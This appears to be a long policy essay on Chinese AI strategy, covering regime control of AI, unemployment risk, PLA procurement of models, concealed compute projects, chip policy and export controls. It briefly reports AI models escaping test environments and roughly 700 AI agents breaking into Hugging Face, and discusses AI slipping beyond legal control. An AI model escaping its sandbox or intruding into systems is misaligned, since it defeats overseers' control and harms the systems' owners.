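An obedient AI system does not protect a ruler if someone else can give it orders. A general who receives a strange order in the ruler's name may call to check it, or recognise that the ruler would never have sent it. A machine that accepts any correctly signed order would obey anyone who stole the signing key. Training it to question suspicious orders would reduce this danger, but it could then refuse the ruler's own orders too.

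The system might also act in ways that nobody intended, as the Chinese and American models did when they got out of test environments. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to AI that escapes legal and political control. His argument is legal theory and does not establish that today's systems are beyond control. But it does show that a strong state is not necessarily good at controlling machines, since there is no reason to expect the threats of prison that work on engineers and company founders to work on software.

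R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) suggests that human guards threaten a ruler in fewer situations than it seems. Soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a serious outside threat can make them more loyal. An AI company or security agency might hesitate to remove a ruler for a similar reason, because it would then have to govern a hostile country. This restraint would largely disappear if AI made the country easy to control afterwards.

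The period before AI can fully replace people may be the most dangerous for a ruler, because generals and police chiefs who expect to lose their influence have a reason to act while they still have it. The ruler could reassure them by keeping humans in important positions, but he would then give up much of the independence from subordinates that made AI attractive. He could also divide computing power among rival companies and agencies, as earlier rulers divided their armies. Each would then be less dangerous, but none would have enough chips for the largest training runs. This caution may be one reason China's government has not publicly pooled its best chips in a single project, though commercial competition and the poor quality of many data centres are simpler explanations.

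### Job losses and the choice of speed

Rapid deployment of AI could create the kind of unrest that surveillance is supposed to contain. Some of the AI agents that China wants in wide use by 2030 will do work that companies now pay people to do. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city to limit Baidu's driverless cars, complaining that they were taking drivers' work. A mayor who subsidises AI could therefore improve his record on growth but damage it on jobs and stability.

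China's Communist Party has survived large job losses before. State companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s, and many protested, but the protests mostly stayed local. The economy was growing quickly, and private employers hired many of the unemployed. AI might eliminate office jobs across the country at once, including those of educated young people in big cities, who may find it easier to organise. It could also make the country rich enough to compensate workers who lose their jobs.

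The estimates for police AI give a rough sense of scale. If surveillance reduced unrest by a quarter, a one-third increase in the underlying causes would cancel the whole benefit (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). The ruler also has to consider insiders:

yearly risk = risk of revolt × (1 − effect of surveillance) × (1 + effect of job losses) + risk from insiders × (1 + effect of new dependence)

Suppose that without more AI, a ruler has a 3% chance each year of falling to a revolt and a 2% chance of falling to insiders. With more AI, surveillance reduces the risk of revolt by a quarter, job losses increase it by 20%, and dependence on AI companies increases the insider risk by 10%. His total risk would fall slightly, from 5% to 4.9%, and he would have reason to speed up AI development. If job losses increased the risk of revolt by 40% instead, his total risk would rise to about 5.4%, and he would have reason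 to hold back. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a modest change in one guess can reverse the ruler's decision even if his goal stays the same.

A ruler who believes that falling behind the United States would endanger his regime may accept more unrest at home to develop AI, especially if he thinks the armed forces need it, while one who expects American progress to stall can wait. A ruler's age may also matter, because surveillance can help him within months, but the danger from AI that replaces officials and generals may arrive after his rule ends.

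A government can also adopt AI at different speeds for different uses. It could introduce facial recognition quickly in police stations while delaying driverless taxis, or encourage AI in factories that are short of workers while restricting it in offices. If fear of unemployment led Beijing to slow the spread of AI agents, the same fear might lead it to spend more on police AI. Chinese developers could meanwhile keep training frontier models.

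## Military AI and secret programmes

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI mainly so they can see and decide faster than an enemy. Their planners describe modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave units better machinery, informatisation connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI that analyses the data and helps commanders act on it. Under a theory called system destruction warfare, the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its command posts, sensors and communications, and AI would help to find the weak points.

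Much of what outsiders know about these plans comes from the PLA's own procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that PLA units published in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to predict social unrest from news and business data, pick out submarines from underwater noise, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out ideas and expected many to fail.

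McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* adds later requests, including one from March 2025 for a cyber training range. Evidence of working systems is scarcer. Most of it comes from two Reuters investigations and a military parade in September 2025. One investigation appeared in TechCentral in October 2025, and the other in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the parade.

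| Use | What units have requested | What anyone has shown or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Translation, forecasts of unrest, submarine detection | A military academy tested target recognition in simulated operations at sea |
| Command decisions | Systems that suggest plans and allocate resources | A university claimed to have assessed 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds |
| Drones and robots | Control of 80 aircraft at once; robot dogs that scout together | Drones and unmanned combat aircraft on parade; a self-driving support vehicle; armed robot dogs in drills |
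| Cyber operations | A training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | Little public evidence |
| Information campaigns | Deepfake tools with source material in at least ten languages | Reported use of generative AI in campaigns aimed at Taiwan |

Only the drills and the Taiwan campaigns suggest that AI has been used outside a laboratory or a display. Pictures of a robot dog cannot show whether AI or a soldier with a remote control was directing it. The self-driving vehicle is the P60, which the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It runs on DeepSeek. The 48-second claim comes from Xi'an Technological University, whose researchers said human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and fast assessments are of little use if they are wrong.

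### What a procurement notice proves

A military unit publishes a request and sometimes a later notice naming the winner. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

State-owned defence companies and military-linked research institutes still won the most contracts individually, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 and China Electronics Technology Group with 90. But 243 of the 338 winners (72%) reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. The 243 firms won almost half of the contracts awarded to the 338 winners but only about a quarter of the money, as calculated from the study's figures. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with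 $747,000 for state-owned companies.

These firms' share of all military AI work is probably smaller than the share the study measured. The study could not count classified work, which is more likely to go to companies the PLA already trusts, whereas the PLA publishes requests partly to attract new suppliers. Firms with no reported state ownership are also not necessarily private, and the researchers expect that many of these firms have informal ties to the state.

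The notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million over two years. DeepSeek raised about 28 times as much in its October 2026 funding round. The total is a minimum, because it leaves out secret contracts and about a quarter of the public ones, but there is no sign in it of a military programme on the scale of a frontier developer.

Growth is also hard to measure. Award notices rose by 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but it used a different sample, so its count can't be compared with the newer one to calculate a growth rate.

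An award shows that a unit chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered, and some bids are dishonest. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports at least 21 penalties for misconduct in bidding for military contracts between 2021 and 2026. The gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards also does not mean that two-thirds of the requests failed, because units may not publish every award and the researchers lacked a set of notices from early 2023.

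The 9,000 requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. So other researchers can't easily check a translation, recount the requests using a narrower definition of AI, or match a request to a later award or cancellation. If China withdraws more records, the drop in visible notices could be mistaken for a drop in demand.

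### How civilian models reach the military

The simplest way for the PLA to get a good language model is to pay a contractor to download one. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private firms won most of the contracts. These documents were few for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but they show a clear preference for DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen tenders in 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

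McFaul and Bresnick describe requests ranging from office work to combat. In August 2025 one unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. The United States bars the export of these chips to China.

A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives adds Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax to the list. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has explored running these models on isolated internal networks. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (Z.ai) several times, most recently in August, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

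Open weights make military use of AI hard to stop. A company that sells access to a model through its own service can close a customer's account and keep records of what the customer asked. A developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model independently, and outsiders cannot see a model running on an isolated network. Meta, the owner of Facebook, faced this problem in 2024. TRT World's *Keeping Beijing out of cookie jar* reports that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's open Llama 2 model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them.

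Military use of a model is weak evidence about its developer's intentions, because a contractor could have installed it without the developer's help. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but the procurement notices can't confirm it. American blacklists are not good evidence of military use either. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and the reasons that Holland & Knight (2026) summarise are projects with the industry ministry and indirect links to the agency that supervises state-owned companies. Neither reason depends on the PLA using their models.

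The PLA draws on closed American models indirectly, through distillation. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that used the technique. In one, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model which could run entirely inside military networks. Other researchers used distillation to make a model small enough to run on a drone, so that the drone could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operator.

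The PLA can get China's best open models the day they are released. Turning them into systems that soldiers can rely on probably takes much longer, and some of the PLA's own experts doubt that the models are ready.

### Officers' doubts

Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy, whom Cheung and Lau cite, consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones. They think V3 would suit such drones better but reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The size comparison is confused, because the full versions of R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters. Other military researchers worry about leaks, tampering with open-source code, and decisions that nobody can explain.

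The official position in China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, is that commanders must stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase came from greater coverage of AI in general, since the share of AI articles that made the point rose only from about 5% to 6%. The usual argument is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, so its articles are evidence of the official position and not of what officers privately think.

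Xi has meanwhile removed many of the commanders that the newspaper calls irreplaceable. After investigations of two more generals in January 2026, the seven-seat commission had only two members left, Xi and a career discipline official. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees AI as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but Lim finds almost no support for this in the newspaper.

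The newspaper also discusses bad data. One article warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article connecting the purges with the quality of military data. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, and an AI system that plans operations from such reports would overestimate it too. This is a military case of Yang's authoritarian data problem, and it affects systems that use readiness and supply reports much more than those that use sonar or cameras.

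Rong and Hu (2025), two academics at the PLA's National Defence University, raise larger doubts in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article in *PLA Daily*. They use the English abbreviation AGI, so they clearly mean artificial general intelligence rather than general-purpose AI. They ask whether an army could give AGI the authority to fire. Withholding that authority would make AGI a much weaker deterrent, but granting it would let machines decide who lives and dies. They also doubt that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and urge China to guard against an enemy's surprise attack using AGI.

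The article is good evidence that some senior military thinkers take AGI seriously, but it does not describe a programme, and its English translator found no visible follow-up. The article matters more because Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that China is not racing to AGI, has acknowledged that he cannot see what China's defence sector is doing.

### Could China hide a frontier project?

McFaul and Bresnick believe commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA's requests for DeepSeek and Qwen fit that view, since units with access to a better state model would have less reason to ask for them. But a tightly guarded state project would not share its model with ordinary units, so the requests are only weak evidence that no such project exists.

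One large training run would be fairly easy to hide. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million that Zakaria thinks China can use, and the margin of error in his estimate is many times larger than the number the run would need. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the run would draw about 200 megawatts. That is less than a large aluminium smelter draws, and less than 0.02% of China's electricity.

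How visible the project would be depends largely on where the chips are.

| Trace | At a new, separate site | Inside commercial data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Power | New power lines and cooling equipment, visible from space | Well hidden, since heavy training draws much the same power whoever owns the model |
| Chips | Large deliveries to a buyer with no known business | Hidden among a cloud company's orders, unless other customers run short |
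| Construction | Very hard to hide | Little to see if the cluster is already big enough |
| Researchers | People leave their jobs and stop publishing | Partly hidden, since staff can keep their employers and titles |

Military buyers already use this kind of disguise on a small scale. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found that they had obtained restricted chips through shell companies, renamed firms and rented computing. In July 2024 one PLA unit openly asked to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. In September 2026 CSET assessed a proposal for location checks on AI chips. These checks might show regulators that an American chip was in a particular building, but not whose model it was training.

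A secret project with no visible buildings can still be detected if its researchers disappear from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. This clue would be less reliable in AI, where companies also stop publishing to protect their products. DeepSeek's small staff suggests that a capable team might need only hundreds of people.

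A project meant to overtake the Americans would be much harder to conceal, because it would need compute for years of experiments as well as for one final run. If it used one million H100-equivalents, it would draw about 1.4 gigawatts and take up more than half of the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and their competitors would lose many of their best chips, so their releases would probably slow down and the price of computing would rise. Outsiders might still misread these signs, because the American rule on renting chips abroad could cause the same delays and shortages in 2027.

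The state could also take over a company's model before its release, which would leave almost no physical trace. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the companies held back their best models, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a model had been delayed for commercial reasons or transferred to the military.

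It is quite possible that China has a secret model about as good as its public ones, or a few months better. A secret model far ahead of the best American ones is unlikely for now, mainly because China lacks the chips. Intelligence agencies may know more, since an informant or an intercepted message could reveal things that don't show up in satellite images.

### What China and the United States have agreed

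In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists this among the two countries' few joint efforts on AI's gravest dangers. The agreement has no inspections, and compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but checking this promise would mean examining the software that controls the missiles, which neither country would willingly show and either could change after the visit. The promise also sets no limit on how far the human may rely on AI, so a leader could order a launch himself because an AI system had produced a false warning of incoming missiles.

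The newer arrangement covers accidents and other AI incidents. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit days later without a formal AI agreement. But on 26 September China's foreign ministry announced an incident channel and an official dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November. The White House described the channel in similar terms. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or who would use it.

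In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Until they do, silence on the channel could mean that nothing has happened, a company hasn't reported an incident, or a government has decided not to share it.

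A call would not prove an attack was an accident either. The other government would want to see records of what the AI system did, and these might reveal how the model works or how the caller's security agencies monitor it. If the system belonged to a secret programme, the caller would also have to admit the programme existed.

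## Sudden policy reversals and filtered information

A forecaster who knew about every Chinese chip, laboratory and plan could still be badly wrong about China's AI if Xi Jinping changed his mind. When a leader faces few checks, nobody can delay or stop his decisions, good or bad, so the range of likely outcomes is wider than in a country where courts and rivals can. Such a leader also tends to hear bad news late, because the people who report to him depend on his approval.

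### What happens when a leader dies

It is hard to measure how much a leader affects the economy, because countries often change leaders when the economy is already changing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 such deaths with enough data among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after.

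Growth changes from one five-year period to the next in any country, but after these deaths the variance of the changes was 31% larger than normal. That excess gives the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average:

effect = standard deviation of yearly growth × √(excess variance ÷ years compared)

The standard deviation of growth in these countries was 6 percentage points, so the effect was 6 × √(0.31 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Among autocrats, the excess was 62% and the effect was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy more than a fifth larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The researchers detected no effect in democracies. As a check, they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, and the effect disappeared.

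Growth hardly changed on average after an autocrat's death, because some successors did better and others did worse. Such a death therefore makes a country's future less certain. Studying the successor may not reduce that uncertainty much. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

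China's economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, in the years with data, and 5.9% after he died in 1976, one of the most dramatic changes in the study. But Jones and Olken found that leaders strongly affected growth in autocracies without political parties and had no detectable effect in those with them. China has one of the largest parties in the world. Both groups in the comparison are small, however, and a party restrains a leader only if its other members dare to oppose him. Xi is 73, and the legislature removed the two-term limit on his presidency in 2018. The study is evidence that unchecked leaders can affect economic growth, but it can't show how much Xi matters to Chinese AI.

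### Why bad news arrives late

An official who reports a failure may lose his job, so he softens the report. His superior, with the same worry, softens it again. Suppose a report passes through four levels and each leaves out a quarter of the bad news it receives. The leader then hears less than a third of the bad news (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). He sees little reason to change the policy, and the problem grows until nobody can hide it. He then has to react to a lot of bad news at once, and few people can object if he abandons the policy within days.

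Official statistics give some idea of how much governments exaggerate. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with changes in their night-time light, which satellites record and governments cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, a government reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. After ten years, the economy would be 22% larger, but the official figures would show 31%.

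Autocracies still produced less light for the same reported growth after Martínez allowed for countries' economic structure and level of development, and the difference was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. He explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies avoid inflating figures others can check, such as trade, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. By the same reasoning, China's figures for chip imports are probably more reliable than its figures for data-centre investment.

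The 35% figure is an average over many autocracies, so it should not be used to correct China's growth figures. It also covers only what governments publish, and leaders may have better figures in private. Democracies exaggerate too. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that when democratic governments overstated growth by about 1%, support for the incumbents rose by about 0.5%.

### The end of zero-Covid

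Chinese authorities withheld information at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and the city's mayor later said on television that he had needed authorisation to release information. Beijing locked the city down the same month. For the next two years, lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine kept deaths in China very low.

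The Omicron variant spread much faster, which made this policy far harder to maintain. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. Xi still defended zero-Covid at the Party congress on 16 October. In November the government shortened quarantines but said it was keeping the policy. Then a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue, and protests spread to several large cities. On 7 December, 52 days after Xi's speech, the government dropped most testing and let people with mild cases isolate at home.

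The country was not ready, as only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The health authorities stopped publishing daily case numbers in late December, and later reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. The official figure excluded the many people who died at home, so the two are not directly comparable, but it gave little idea of how many people had died.

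Filtered information explains only part of this. Local officials had reason to play down the harm lockdowns did, because an outbreak threatened their careers more, but national leaders can't have missed the closure of Shanghai. Xi had also tied his reputation to the policy and may not have wanted to abandon it before the party congress. By December the virus was spreading so quickly in Beijing that the policy may already have failed when the government dropped it. In October 2022 forecasters could have been confident that zero-Covid would end eventually, but many expected it to end after months of preparation, once the legislature had met in March 2023.

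### The campaign against technology companies

The campaign against China's technology companies began abruptly and took much longer to end. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 3 November the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, which would have made it the world's largest to date. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) the following April. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it sold shares in New York, and required companies that tutored children in school subjects to operate as non-profits.

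Chinese officials had real complaints about technology companies' monopolies, risky lending and handling of personal data. But several agencies acted at once, because each had good reason to show enthusiasm for the leadership's latest priority, much as cities do when they all build data centres. Technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars. In March 2022, after another steep fall, Vice Premier Liu He promised the campaign would end soon. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma to a meeting with business leaders that also included DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

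The effect on AI is hard to judge. The campaign left companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which later became important AI developers and investors, with less money and confidence. But it mainly targeted finance and consumer services, and the state kept supporting chips and AI throughout, so it would have been wrong to conclude in 2021 that Beijing had turned against technology as a whole. Some investors and engineers may have moved into chips and AI because those fields looked politically safer.

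### Beijing's line on Nvidia chips

Chinese companies need permission from two governments to buy Nvidia's better chips, and both governments have changed their minds.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20 | Companies have already bought almost 1.5 million |
| July and August 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Questions Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discourages purchases |
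| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows the H200, case by case | Restricts imports |
| July and August 2026 | Approvals continue | Lets leading companies import a limited number |
| November 2026 | Tightens rules on chips abroad that serve Chinese companies | Still withholds approval for large imports |

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. Beijing was about to relax its position. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some, stating how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according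 to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so the stockpile would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria says are inside China. By approving the imports, a few officials could therefore add more computing power in weeks than most forecasters would expect domestic production to add in months.

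The stockpile figure is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for the whole family of chips that includes the H200. Based on CNA's figures, an eight-chip server cost around $300,000 in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Nvidia may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong, or may have recorded the sales in a different quarter. If neither is true, one of the figures is probably wrong.

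Beijing's policy is less erratic than the dates suggest. It wants Chinese companies to train good models, which requires Nvidia chips, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips so that domestic manufacturers can grow. Officials reportedly asked companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models. The government can let in more foreign chips when computing power is scarce and fewer when Huawei has more to sell. Outsiders can work out these aims but not how many chips officials will approve next month, so forecasts of Chinese purchases have often been wrong.

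On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping these licensed chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no reason. Beijing can still decide what happens to the chips that have already reached Hong Kong, but for now it can't rely on getting more.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced it would buy the company, reportedly for about $2 billion. Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, but it closed early in the year. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

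On 27 April, China's planning commission prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the companies to undo it. The announcement was one line long, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, called the move unexpected.

Stopping the founders from travelling was a warning sign, since governments rarely do that over a routine review. But the review could have ended with a fine or conditions on the use of Chinese technology. Undoing the deal was an extreme outcome, because Meta already owned Manus and had built some of Manus's technology into its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that it was meant largely to deter similar deals and to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. If so, a forecaster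 who looked only at Manus and the law would have missed an important part of the government's reasoning.

The reversal harmed Manus less than one might expect. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that the company became independent again on 1 September. In October it raised more than $500 million, and Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) cites earlier reports of a $4 billion valuation, twice Meta's purchase price. Other Chinese founders have probably still learned that moving to Singapore does not put a company beyond Beijing's reach.

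### The October 2026 draft export controls

Six months later the government proposed to bring cases like Manus under export control. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of restricted exports. Of the 23 AI technologies, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

A company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of these conditions:

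- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

The first threshold has no effect yet. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models had crossed the second threshold by 20 October, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could stay under it with a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, but a good model of that size might still be in the top ten of some ranking. The draft does not name a ranking body, so officials would have a lot of freedom to decide which models qualify.

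Training data can also trigger the controls, whatever a model's size. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a model could be exempt from the licence requirement if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met several safety conditions.

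The planned export curbs would have large exemptions. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps, websites and other online services. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would qualify for streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a developer that owned the servers might also get an automatic licence. An analyst cited in the article thinks it is unclear how immediate clearance would work in practice.

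The licences are only a proposal, but the duty to register exports began at once and covers transfers that companies had already started. Companies must register when they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or pass control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of China introducing such a duty alongside a draft.

Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026). If that wording is accurate, companies may already be treating the register as an approval system, although registration is not supposed to be a form of permission. The register has not stopped important releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi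 K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Comments closed on 15 November, and no final rule had appeared by early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) called the scope unsettled on 20 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described it as still undecided on 1 December. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the measures as a proposal. Even a final text might not settle the matter, because officials could slow open-weight releases by delaying licences that are meant to be automatic.

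### Why an average can mislead

Possible policy reversals matter more in longer-range forecasts. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of a major reversal affecting AI. The chance of three years without one is then 0.8³, or about 51%. With a yearly chance of 10% it would be 73%, and with 30% it would be 34%. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, which depends on what counts as major and is probably higher in some years than in others, for example around a Party congress.

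Suppose also that China would have six million H100-equivalents after three years without a reversal and three million with one. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is about 4.5 million, which would be wrong by about 1.5 million in either case. A forecast would be more useful if it gave both numbers and the chance of each. A reversal could also help China's AI, for example if officials ended a campaign or let in more chips.

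### Democracies reverse course too

American chip policy has been at least as changeable as China's. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI technology. The rule included the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that China's draft now uses. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the United States changed its rules on chips for Chinese companies four times. Shivam reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department also directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5.

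This is a good objection to treating sudden reversals as unique to autocracies. It is less of a problem for Jones and Olken's explanation, which depends on how many constraints a leader faces. Export controls are one of the areas where American presidents have the most freedom, because they can change them without a vote in Congress. Personal ties also matter there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* connects Trump's approval of the H200 with his relationship with Jensen Huang, who lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the shipments stopped. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the November restrictions to divisions within the administration.

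Outsiders do get more information about American policy. Officials have to answer questions in Congress, the government publishes its rules with explanations, and companies can challenge the rules in court. This makes it easier to see a dispute before it ends in a new policy, though it doesn't make Trump predictable. The Chinese officials who blocked the Manus deal gave almost no public explanation.

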